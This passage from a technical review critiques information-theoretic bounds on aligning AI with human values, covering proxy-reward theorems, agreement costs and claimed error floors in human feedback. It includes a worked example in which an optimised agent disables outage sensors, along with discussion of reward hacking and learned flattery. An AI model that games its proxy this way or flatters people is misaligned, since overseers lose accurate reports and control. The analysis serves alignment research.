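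$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, b\big), \qquad d(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

where $q$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. The baseline $b$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an arbitrary score.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

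$$d(0.5\,\|\,0.01) = 0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

and dividing by one millionth gives about 2.3 million bits.

The proof is easiest to follow in a special case that Marklund and colleagues work through. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each is safe with probability $p$ and attainable with probability $q$, independently of all the others. The agent takes the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

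Suppose $q$ is one in four. Deciding which outcomes are attainable is then equivalent to giving each outcome one of four colours at random, drawing a colour, and making only the outcomes of that colour attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. If red is drawn, the agent will take the red outcome that the proxy ranks highest, and likewise for the other colours. The proxy therefore determines four picks, one for each colour, and $\hat V$ is the average chance that a pick is safe.

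Each pick has a price in bits. Without any information about the designer's preferences, a pick is safe with probability $p$. Raising that to $V_i$ takes at least $d(V_i\|p)$ bits, by the data processing inequality. The rewards of red outcomes carry no information about the rewards of blue ones, so the prices add up. With $L = 1/q$ colours,

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} d(V_i\|p) \;\ge\; L\, d(\hat V\|p)$$

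The last step holds because $d$ is convex. A proxy that is very reliable for some colours and unreliable for others needs at least as many bits as one that is equally reliable for all. With a million colours, the proxy has to supply a million picks, each of which takes 2.33 bits.

The general proof replaces the colours with the proxy's ranking of outcomes. If the agent can reach any given outcome at most one time in a million, the best it can do is spread its choices over the top million outcomes in the ranking, and those have to be good on average. The baseline includes half a standard deviation because the proof rounds negative true rewards up to zero.

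With the threshold at 0.5, the bound depends much more on attainability than on how rare good outcomes are:

| Baseline | Every outcome attainable | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 740 | 740,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9,000 | 9.0 million |

Lowering the baseline 10,000-fold, from 0.01 to one in a million, multiplies the requirement by less than four, while lowering attainability 1,000-fold multiplies it by 1,000.

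Whether 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) is too many depends on how the designer supplies them. At 0.36 bits per comparison, it would take at least 6.5 million comparisons. At four minutes per comparison, that would occupy about 215 people for a year, which a large developer could afford. At an attainability of one in a billion, the comparisons would occupy 215,000 people for a year.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. But the factor $d$ depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one record in a hundred is safe, pointing to a safe one in a shared list takes about 6.6 bits, however long each record is. For $d$ to reach a terabyte, only about one outcome in $2^{10^{13}}$ could be safe. Safe outcomes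 may be that rare among all conceivable records, since almost all of those are gibberish. Most of the bits would then serve to distinguish records of a working grid from gibberish, which is not the difficult part of specifying human values.

### Rules that cover many outcomes

Independence between outcomes is the assumption that fits human values worst. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether a blackout an hour longer is bad. The assumption also rules out any general notion of safety, since such a notion would determine the values of many outcomes at once.

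In the running example, a person's ten answers determine how good every outcome is, so $r^*$ contains 10 bits, and no proxy can hold more than 10 bits of information about it. If rewards are independent, however, every further outcome adds information that the designer has not yet conveyed (0.08 bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe). Theorem 1 therefore assumes, rather than shows, that human values are complex in this extreme way, and derives what a proxy would then need.

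Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, so an agent that learns about one outcome can generalise to the whole group. The rewards of different groups are independent. Theorem 2 gives the same formula, except that $q$ is now the highest attainability of any group. A group's attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could steer the outcome into that group.

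They argue that this hardly helps. Similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so they consider a predictable environment in which an agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none. A group is then no easier to attain than any one of its members. If $q$ was one in a million for single outcomes, it is also one in a million for groups, so the requirement is still 2.3 million bits.

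This depends on the outcomes in a group being attainable together. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. An agent can attain a group of $m$ outcomes if it can attain at least one of them, and the probability of this is $1-(1-10^{-6})^m$.

| Outcomes in each group | Chance that the group is attainable | Multiplier $1/q$ | Bits required |
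|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

For large groups the multiplier falls to about one, and the bound falls to a few bits.

Independence is also an idealisation, but in one respect the truth may be even further from what Marklund and colleagues assume. Detailed outcomes are hard to attain mainly because they include details that the agent doesn't control. Suppose exactly one of a million possible weather records will come true, and the agent can keep the grid running in any weather. The outcome "the grid runs and the weather follows record 417" is then attainable in only one environment in a million, while the group of outcomes "the grid runs, whatever the weather" is attainable in all of them. The group is so much easier to attain than any member because no two of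 its members are attainable in the same environment.

None of this proves that a few bits are enough. The lower bound is 2.3 bits, but the true requirement could still be billions. Theorem 2 also assumes the agent already knows the groups. An agent that didn't know which outcomes count as "the grid runs" would need more bits to learn it, though a model trained on human writing may already have the concept. If people's preferences depend on fine details, the groups will be small and the multiplier large. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch an objective once they find a particular failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The number of patches a designer needs depends on how many failures each one prevents, which neither theorem establishes.

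### Limiting capability

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker agent can do well with very little information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They limit the agent with the same kind of penalty as RLHF uses, which penalises drift from a starting policy with weight $\beta$. The optimisation pressure $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, so a higher pressure means a weaker penalty. The starting policy is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences.

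Theorem 3 applies whenever some of those policies might really be better than others. For any number of bits, however small, there is then a proxy that contains no more than that much information about $r^*$, and a pressure $\lambda$ at which the agent beats the contemporary value $V_0$. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple $k$ of the true reward plus independent noise. A little pressure moves the agent slightly towards policies that score well. The noise favours bad policies as often as good ones, so its effect averages out at first, and the true value rises at the rate

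$$\left.\frac{d\hat V_\lambda}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0} = k \times \text{average variance of true value among the starting policies}$$

A small example shows both the gain and the danger. Suppose that a million strategies for running a power grid look equally good to the designer. All but one have a true reward of either 0.6 or 0.4, split about evenly, and the proxy scores them correctly. The exception disables the outage sensors, and has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of −1. The agent chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy reward}}$, which solves the penalised problem.

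| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of disabling the sensors | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 95% | 0.98 | −0.91 |

The proxy is wrong about one strategy in a million. That mistake is harmless at moderate pressure but determines the result at high pressure. The average proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at 20.

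The theorem guarantees that some safe and useful level of pressure exists for a suitable proxy, but it gives no way to find it, and the gain over $V_0$ may be tiny. The proof also uses a proxy whose errors are unrelated to the true reward, whereas errors in real judgements may not average out. If people tend to prefer the more flattering answer even when it is less accurate, then training on their judgements will favour flattery at any pressure.

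Developers already limit optimisation with this penalty and by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that this also limits how useful the system can be. Limiting optimisation also affects what Theorem 1 implies about current models. They say their results apply to any objective that comes out of a modern industrial pipeline, but concede that a model trained this way and then deployed with frozen weights isn't explicitly maximising an objective over outcomes. They leave open whether such a model behaves as if it were. The results also don't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when a developer trains a model to imitate what people do.

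### Learning preferences during operation

Limiting an agent's capability makes it less useful. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents might avoid this loss by continuing to learn people's preferences while they work. An agent could learn from the designer's responses to its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and pick up some preferences from its surroundings.

The paper's proof suggests why this might help so much. The number of bits is multiplied by a million because the designer has to settle the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the colour example, a designer who knew which colour would come up would need only one pick, which takes 2.33 bits, instead of a million picks. Real designers know less than that, but more than nothing. If they could rule out all but 1,000 of the million colours, they would need about 2,300 bits.

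An agent that has learned how its environment works can limit its questions to outcomes it could bring about. If one in a hundred of those outcomes is safe and the agent asks about them one at a time, it will need 100 questions on average to find a safe one. Each yes/no answer conveys only 0.08 bits, but 100 questions is far fewer than 6.5 million comparisons.

This calculation is optimistic. The answers have to arrive before the agent does anything irreversible. The person has to recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description, which may be hard if the plan is complicated or the description is misleading. And when circumstances change, the agent has to ask again, which takes more of its overseers' limited attention.

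The agent also needs a reason to ask, which it lacks if it maximises a fixed proxy, because an answer can't change what it is maximising. Continued learning therefore requires an objective under which people's later answers count as evidence about what the agent should have been pursuing all along. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when this averts catastrophe to future work.

### The cost of reaching agreement

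Nayebi's model, which has no proxy or maximiser, treats alignment as a conversation in which $N$ parties, including both people and AI systems, try to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The parties start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed on an objective if, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, any two of them expect scores that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. They must agree on all $M$ objectives.

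Nayebi first allows the parties unlimited computing power, perfect rationality and messages without noise. Proposition 1 states that there are objectives, sets of states and starting beliefs for which every possible way of communicating needs at least

$$\Omega\big(M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\big) \text{ bits}$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets.

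The conference paper leaves the proof to an extended version, but a small case shows how such a bound arises. Suppose that a person and an AI system are discussing a plan. Only the person knows how acceptable the plan is, a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and only the system knows how effective it is, another such number $y$. The two numbers are independent, every value is equally likely, and the plan's score is their average. Each party knows its own number and has to estimate the other's. Their expected scores then differ by

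$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(x-\hat x)-(y-\hat y)\big|$$

where $\hat x$ is the system's estimate of $x$ and $\hat y$ is the person's estimate of $y$. The two errors are independent, so the parties can't count on them to cancel out. They can agree reliably only if each has learned the other's number to within roughly $\varepsilon$. Locating a number between 0 and 1 that precisely takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 6.6 bits for a tolerance of 0.01, and halving the tolerance costs one more bit.

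With $M$ objectives that depend on unrelated facts, the parties have to do this $M$ times. The factor of $N^2$ matches the number of pairs that have to agree, $N(N-1)/2$. Simple cases allow a shortcut. If the score is an average of $N$ private numbers, everyone can report to a coordinator who sends back the total, so the number of messages grows only in proportion to $N$. Nayebi claims that for some objectives no shortcut does better than $N^2$. In oversight this factor may matter less than $M$, since nobody needs every AI system to agree with every other.

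### Whether "all human values" are too many

The bound alone doesn't support Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". For two parties and a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring the unknown constant, a thousand objectives would need about 27,000 bits, which a person conveying 10 bits a second could send in 45 minutes. A million objectives would need 27 million bits, which would take one person about a month of continuous transmission, or a few hundred people a few hours each.

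The problem becomes intractable if the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of possible states. A world with 100 independent yes/no features has about $10^{30}$ states. If people had a separate value for each state, no feasible amount of communication would be enough. Nayebi states that an exponentially large or high-entropy set of values forces an exponential amount of communication, but the theorem doesn't show that human values are such a set.

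It is also unclear how to count values. The ten trade-offs in the running example can combine in 1,024 ways. There are 1,024 objectives to agree on if a person judges each combination separately, with no connection between the judgements, but only ten if the ten answers settle every combination. The same issue arises with independent rewards in Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues. Both results give large numbers when each case has to be settled separately, and much smaller ones when a few principles cover many cases.

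Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal reasoners, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems. This is right for any given set of objectives. However, the bound assumes ideal reasoners and the worst possible objectives, and the objectives people actually care about may be much easier to agree on.

Agreement in this sense is different from alignment as most people understand it. All parties use the same scoring function for each objective and disagree only about the state of the world. An AI system could agree with a person about how honest a statement is and still not care about honesty. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts as agreement if the system persuades the person to adopt its estimate.

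Under further assumptions, the cost depends on the number of states as well. Proposition 3 concerns conversations in which each bit can shift the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor, and in which the parties first work out a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method. For some objectives and starting beliefs, they then need at least

$$\Omega\big(M N^2\,[\,D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\,]\big) \text{ bits}$$

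where $D$ is the number of states and $\nu$ measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. With a million states and $\nu = 0.5$, the first term in the square brackets is 500,000 and the second, for a tolerance of 0.01, is 6.6. The advantage of starting from similar beliefs can therefore be enormous.

Nayebi also proves that the parties can always eventually agree, and gives a procedure for doing so. For parties with limited computing power, the guarantee is very weak. Even with two parties, one objective, shared starting beliefs and a tolerance of one half, the procedure could take up to about $10^{10^{13}}$ basic steps. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't establish how hard agreement is.

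Based on the bounds, Nayebi advises reducing $M$ by agreeing on a short list of the values that matter most. One candidate is corrigibility, which roughly means that a system accepts correction and doesn't resist shutdown. Such a list is a much smaller target than everything people value, but it leaves overseers more to do later, because a system with only those values still needs instructions.

### Rare states

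Another of Nayebi's results concerns parties that can learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing random samples. Suppose two parties' beliefs differ only about one state, by a probability of about $\nu$. Proposition 5 implies that finding the difference can take on the order of $1/\nu$ samples. For a state with a probability of one in a million, that is about a million samples. Nayebi then considers a state whose probability is around $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with $D$. With 50 states, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

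The exponential growth comes from choosing such an improbable state. A world with 50 states doesn't have to contain one that rare. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a disagreement about a state with a probability of one in a million can change the expected score by only about a millionth, so the two parties would already count as agreeing at any reasonable tolerance.

Nevertheless, Nayebi takes the result to show that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that in a large enough world there will always be states where the proxy is wrong and nobody has checked. The worry makes more sense alongside the model of Marklund and colleagues. A state that is rare in a random sample may not stay rare when a capable agent is looking for it. In the power-grid example, the strategy that disabled the sensors was one in a million at the start, so it had a negligible effect on the average true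 reward. Under high optimisation pressure, the agent chose it 95 per cent of the time, and the effect was disastrous.

For this reason Nayebi recommends that overseers concentrate on the parts of the state space where mistakes would be most harmful, for instance by searching for failures adversarially, instead of covering everything evenly. This reduces the work if overseers can identify the dangerous states in advance, but the failures that remain will tend to be ones they didn't think of.

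### When an AI draws finer distinctions

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* derives its bound by counting the distinctions that a person and an AI system can each draw. The bound grows with the gap in capacity between them. An agent with limited memory can't tell some histories apart, so it groups them into classes, and the more capable agent has more classes. In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes, and an agent with one distinguished 289.

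If the AI system has $|Q_A|$ classes and the person has $|Q_H|$, the system needs to send at least

$$\log_2|Q_A| - \log_2|Q_H|$$

bits at each step for the person to follow what it intends. In the simulated example this is about 1.4 bits. The proof is a counting argument. If the person lumps together more of the system's classes than there are different messages, then two of those classes must share a message, and the person will sometimes misread the system's intention.

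The formula assumes that all classes are equally common. When some are much more common than others, the requirement can be lower, by a factor of up to 19 in one of the paper's tests. The theorem covers messages from the AI system to the person, as in an audit, but the paper also applies it to preference comparisons, where information about values flows from the person to the system. The paper describes its conclusions about RLHF and oversight as qualitative, because nobody yet knows how to count the classes of a real person or language model.

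## Claims that human feedback leaves an irreducible error

The requirements calculated so far are finite, so an organisation with enough time and money could in principle meet them. Some papers make the stronger claim that training on human feedback leaves an error floor, meaning error that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Cao derives a floor from the limited capacity of human judgement. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) derives one from the difference between what people approve of and what is correct. If either claim held in general, hiring more annotators would eventually stop reducing the error.

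### Cao's lower bound

The two stages of Cao's model lead from a person's values $U$ to an inner judgement $H$, and from there to the feedback $Y$. The learner also sees the context $S$, such as a question and two answers to it. Each stage has a capacity:

$$C_{\text{cog}}(s) = \sup I(U;H \mid S=s), \qquad C_{\text{art}}(s) = \sup I(H;Y \mid S=s)$$

The cognitive capacity is the most information that the inner judgement can contain about the values, and the articulation capacity is the most that the feedback can contain about the inner judgement. The first is a maximum over the ways the person could judge, and the second is a maximum over the ways they could express that judgement. Both hold the distribution of values fixed, whereas Shannon's capacity is a maximum over input distributions. The smaller capacity limits the whole channel, and Cao averages it over contexts to get a total capacity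 $C$.

To turn a shortage of information into an error, Cao imagines $M$ equally likely sets of values, each with an action that suits it. On a scale of loss from 0 to 1, the suitable action costs at most $\varepsilon$ and any action that amounts to picking the wrong set costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. Fano's inequality limits how often the learner can pick the right set, so the average loss $R$ satisfies

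$$R \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

with $C$ in bits. Take the 1,024 hypotheses of the running example, one bit of feedback, and a loss of 1 for any wrong list ($\varepsilon = 0$, $\Delta = 1$). The average loss is then at least $1 - 2/10$, or 80 per cent. The actual figure is 99.8 per cent, because the learner still has to guess among 512 hypotheses.

The floor depends heavily on how one measures loss. One of Cao's examples is learning a person's ranking of several items, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so identifying one takes about 21.8 bits, and a learner with only one bit of information picks the wrong ranking at least 91 per cent of the time. But a wrong ranking may have only one of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, so the bound guarantees only that the loss is at least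 2 per cent. Random guessing would get half of the pairs wrong on average.

### Whether more labels help

Cao claims that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk" on the basis that the number of labels does not appear in the bound. However, the number is absent because the learner in the theorem acts on a single signal $Y$ and one context. The theorem also covers a learner with many labels if $Y$ stands for all of them together, but then $C$ must be the capacity of the whole collection, which can grow with every label.

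Suppose that the person's values stay the same and that the judgements are independent of each other given those values. The information in $n$ judgements is then at most the sum of what each conveys, a standard result that Scarlett and Cevher call tensorization. The lower bound on the probability of picking the wrong hypothesis becomes

$$1 - \frac{nC + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

At 0.36 bits per judgement, this reaches zero at 25 judgements, since $25 \times 0.36 + 1 = 10$.

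A lower bound of zero does not show that 25 judgements are enough. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies how to find a position in an ordered list by asking yes/no questions with unreliable answers. The natural target for the number of questions is the logarithm of the list's length divided by the channel capacity, or 28 questions for 1,024 positions and 0.36 bits. Approaching that number takes well-chosen questions, but even a crude method eventually finds the right position. One such method is to ask about each of the ten trade-offs equally often and go with the majority, assuming each answer is right 84 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

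| Judgements in total | Fano's lower bound on the error | Chance that the list contains a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 83% |
| 30 | 0% | 51% |
| 50 | 0% | 28% |
| 90 | 0% | 7% |
| 150 | 0% | 1% |

After 150 judgements, which take ten hours at four minutes each, the learner gets the whole list right 99 per cent of the time. There is no irreducible error, even though each judgement carries only 0.36 bits of information.

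### When there is only one signal

The single-signal reading does fit some situations. When Cao analyses whole datasets, each label has its own draw of values, as if every label came from a new person. An example would be an assistant that asks each new user one yes/no question before acting. Earlier users' answers may show which lists of values are common. But if all 1,024 lists are equally common, the assistant can learn nothing about the next user from those answers, and it will get at least 80 per cent of lists wrong however many people it has served. To do better, it has to ask each user more questions.

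A prompt to a language model can have the same problem. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves that error has a floor when a prompt carries too little information to distinguish between tasks that need different answers. For example, "Book a table at the usual place" doesn't identify a restaurant to a system that has no information about the user, however much general training it has had. The paper also proves a separate floor for systems whose rules forbid the output the user wants, which clearer prompts cannot remove.

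A version of Cao's claim also applies to large datasets. Suppose a reviewer understands only six of the ten trade-offs and answers questions about the other four by a fixed rule unrelated to their values. However many labels the reviewer gives, they carry at most 6 bits in total about those values. Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 30 per cent, and the actual error is 94 per cent because the learner has to guess among 16 lists. The labels all come from a single inner judgement, so they are not independent given the values. Cao's model excludes this case by assuming that people form and express each judgement independently.

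### Why Cao's upper bound need not shrink

Cao also gives an upper bound on the error, using PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of labels, $Q$ is a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data, and $P$ is the distribution after training. The gap shrinks as $m$ grows, provided that the KL term grows more slowly than $m$.

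Cao bounds the average KL term by $mC + m\,I(U;S)$ plus some further terms. This bound grows in proportion to $m$. If the KL term were really that large, and the context revealed nothing about the values, the formula would not fall below about $\sqrt{C/2}$ even with unlimited labels, where $C$ is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). That minimum is 0.35 for 0.36 bits per label and 0.59 for one bit, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1.

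The true error can be far below the upper bound. The KL term reaches Cao's limit only if the model keeps gaining information from every label. If the values are fixed and the model starts with equal probability on 1,024 hypotheses, the KL term cannot exceed $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ nats. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the gap then falls to 0.07 after 1,000 labels and 0.007 after 100,000. So the upper bound doesn't show that extra labels stop helping either.

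### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez's argument does not depend on how many bits a label carries. It assumes that every case $X$ has a correct answer $Y^*$ and that people supply a signal $S$ that may differ from it. The learner picks the model $f$ that best fits the signals. Let $R_H(f)$ be the model's average loss against the human signals and $R^*(f)$ its average loss against the correct answers.

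The theorem makes three main assumptions. All information about the correct answers reaches the learner through human signals. With enough data, the learner fits those signals as well as any available model can. And the models that fit the signals best are all worse at the real task than the best available model, by at least some positive amount:

$$\gamma_H = \inf_{f \,\in\, \arg\min R_H} \big(R^*(f) - \min R^*\big) > 0$$

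Rodriguez Dominguez concludes that the learner's loss on the real task stays at least $\gamma_H$ above the minimum even with unlimited data, and calls this limit "Human-Bounded Intelligence".

The third assumption already contains most of that conclusion. If the best fit to human signals is worse by $\gamma_H$, and the learner converges to the best fit, then the learner ends up worse by $\gamma_H$. The rest of the proof deals with technical conditions for convergence. The theorem is valid, but it does not establish when human signals lead a learner to the wrong model.

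According to Rodriguez Dominguez, human feedback leaves an irreducible error whenever the human signal is not "sufficient", meaning that it loses some information about the correct answer. But lost information does not always cause such an error. Suppose that people choose the correct one of two answers 84 per cent of the time and that their errors are random. Each choice loses about 0.63 of the one bit needed to identify the correct answer. Yet a model that learns which answer people choose more often in each kind of case will be right every time, so $\gamma_H$ is zero.

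The paper presents similar results from six branches of theory as independent support. Two of them, from operator theory and PAC-Bayes theory, again assume that training converges to something other than the target. The causal and category-theoretic results do give a reason for an irreducible error, which is that people may respond identically to cases whose correct answers differ. *NL-PAC* describes the same lack of identifiability for written instructions.

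The information-theoretic version has a different problem. Its proof starts from the claim that a trained model's parameters contain no more information about $Y^*$ than the human signal $S$ does, and uses the rate-distortion function to convert this into a minimum error. For choices that are right 84 per cent of the time, the minimum is 16 per cent. But if the correct answer is always the more honest one, a model can learn this rule from a few hundred noisy choices and then judge every new pair correctly. The proof leaves out the information in the new pair, which lets the model work out the answer once the labels have conveyed the rule.

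### A bias that changes nothing

The sixth result concerns RLHF. Rodriguez Dominguez writes the score that people give a policy $\pi$ (a way of behaving) as its true utility plus a bias:

$$U_H(\pi) = U^*(\pi) + B(\pi)$$

The theorem is false as stated. According to it, if the bias is not the same for every policy, the policy with the highest human score is worse than the truly best one. If the bias equals the true utility, $B = U^*$, it differs between policies whenever their true utilities do. But every score is then double the true utility, so the best policy still scores highest.

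The mistake is in a step that the proof justifies "by symmetry". Let $\pi^*_H$ be the policy that people score highest and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. Since $\pi^*_H$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$,

$$U^*(\pi^*) - U^*(\pi^*_H) \;\le\; B(\pi^*_H) - B(\pi^*)$$

If both policies are equally good, the left side is zero, so the bias towards $\pi^*_H$ is at least as large as the bias towards $\pi^*$. The next step in the proof is that the reverse also holds, and that the same is true of every other policy. Neither conclusion follows, because knowing which policy is truly better gives no information about which one people are biased towards.

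The inequality itself is useful because it shows that a bias can reduce true utility by no more than the difference it makes between policies' scores. If annotators' taste for a confident tone adds between 0 and 0.1 points to each score, choosing the policy with the highest score loses at most 0.1 points of true utility. A bias also does no harm unless it is large enough to reverse a ranking. If it adds 3 points to a flattering answer, that answer will be chosen over an honest one that is truly 2 points better, but not over one that is 5 points better.

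### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez also tested the theory on real preference data, using 1,000 training pairs and 300 test pairs by default and more training data in further runs. Three small reward models learned from the human choices. A mixed score combined each reward model's output with the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to the answer.

| Reward model | 1,000 pairs: human only | Best mix | 8,000 pairs: human only | Mix | 16,000 pairs: human only | Mix |
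|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.461 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.447 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.428 | 0.457 | 0.465 |

Every accuracy in the table is below 0.5, the expected score for random guessing between two options. On 300 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56, so some of these results are consistent with chance. BERT-tiny's 0.399 is not, and reversing its choices would have raised its accuracy to about 0.60. A score that far below chance suggests a fault in the training or scoring, such as reversed labels or ties counted as errors, but the paper does not explain it. When Rodriguez Dominguez reversed 40 per cent of the human labels, BERT-tiny's accuracy fell only from 0.399 to 0.389, which suggests that the model had learned very little from them.

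The paper defines accuracy as "pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons", which on this dataset means how often the reward model agrees with the human choice. A model that reproduced every human choice, biases included, would score 100 per cent. The test cannot detect a gap between what people choose and what is correct, so it does not measure the error floor that the theorem describes.

All three human-only models were more accurate with 16,000 pairs than with 2,000, when they scored between 0.349 and 0.373, so the results also do not show that more labels stop helping. At 8,000 pairs, each human-only model scored slightly higher than mixed labels did, although the paper claims that mixing matched or exceeded human labels at every scale.

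In a synthetic task with a known reward, the accuracies were again close to chance, from 0.493 with human signals alone to 0.510 with none. The clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The extra signal was whether a solution's final answer matched the answer key, which was also how Rodriguez Dominguez measured success. The model chose correctly 69.6 per cent of the time with human signals alone, 98.3 per cent with both signals weighted equally, and 100 per cent with the extra signal alone. The experiment shows that an answer key removes the need for human judgement, but it does not test whether more human labels would have raised the 69.6 per cent.

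On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, checking whether a program worked identified the correct one every time, but mixing this check equally with human-style scores gave 0.481, exactly the same as those scores alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the experiment rescaled the two signals. For example, if it rescaled them within each pair, an equal mix would produce a tie whenever they disagreed, and counting ties as errors would give this result.

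### The claim that harm cannot be specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a related claim about written specifications. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless and $Z$ the specification that developers build into a system. Young's theorem states that the specification always leaves something out:

$$I(O;Z) < H(O)$$

According to the proof sketch, harm is external to the system, so it must contain information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would lack nothing, which contradicts this. Here too, the first step assumes the conclusion. In the running example, a person's values are external to any document, yet a document that lists all ten answers contains all 10 bits.

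Elsewhere Young proposes to test the weaker inequality $I(O;Z) \le H(O)$ by measuring how much people disagree about harm and how well a system predicts their labels. No measurement could refute that inequality, because it holds for any two quantities by definition. Even if the strict version were true, it would not establish how large the gap is, since a specification that captured 99.9 per cent of the information would satisfy it.

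Young's examples also raise the separate problem of ambiguity, which Young calls semantic entropy. In a medical emergency, "minimise harm" could mean treating one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, and people who understand all the facts may disagree about which. If half of the population means one thing and half the other, the ambiguity amounts to one bit. One sentence in the specification could resolve it, but deciding what that sentence should say is hard. Young acknowledges that the assumptions about external reference are open to challenge and that the framework offers little guidance on how much ambiguity particular concepts contain.

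### Random and systematic errors

One correct claim in these arguments is that more labels remove the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Suppose that annotators choose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time on nine tenths of questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the other tenth, perhaps because the wrong answers there sound more authoritative. With few labels, the learner makes mistakes on both kinds of question. With more labels, it makes fewer mistakes on the first kind but becomes more confident in its wrong answers on the second, so its error never falls below 10 per cent, even with unlimited labels.

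Cao suggests that flattery and similar faults appear once a model has learned all the useful information in its feedback and begins to fit the channel's quirks. But if people reward flattery, their labels favour it from the start of training.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to put a number on the damage. Feedback is informative on only a share $\alpha$ of questions, the hard ones. There, people choose the better answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one possible world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in another, and the learner does not know which world it is in. If acting on the wrong world costs $\gamma$, then after $n$ queries the expected loss in the worse case is at least

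$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this lower bound is $0.11\gamma$ after 1,000 queries and less than $0.0001\gamma$ after 10,000. It approaches zero as data accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". Gaikwad also claims that a learner able to recognise the hard questions could reduce the loss to $\gamma/100$ with about 230 judgements of them.

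However, both calculations treat a label as a record of whether the person chose the better answer, while a learner's data show only which answer the person chose. In the simulation that Gaikwad proposes, the better answer to each hard question is reversed between the two worlds. Suppose that A is better in the first world and B in the second. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, people choose A 60 per cent of the time in both worlds, because they lean towards the better answer in the first and the worse answer in the second. No number of these choices will therefore reveal which answer is better, even if the learner can identify exactly which questions are hard. The gap in this example is thus harder to close than Gaikwad's formula implies. Closing it requires some answers that the learner can check without relying on the same people.

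### Signals that don't come from people

Such checks are the remedy that Rodriguez Dominguez proposes. If $S_H$ is the human signal and $S_A$ an additional one, the information they provide together is

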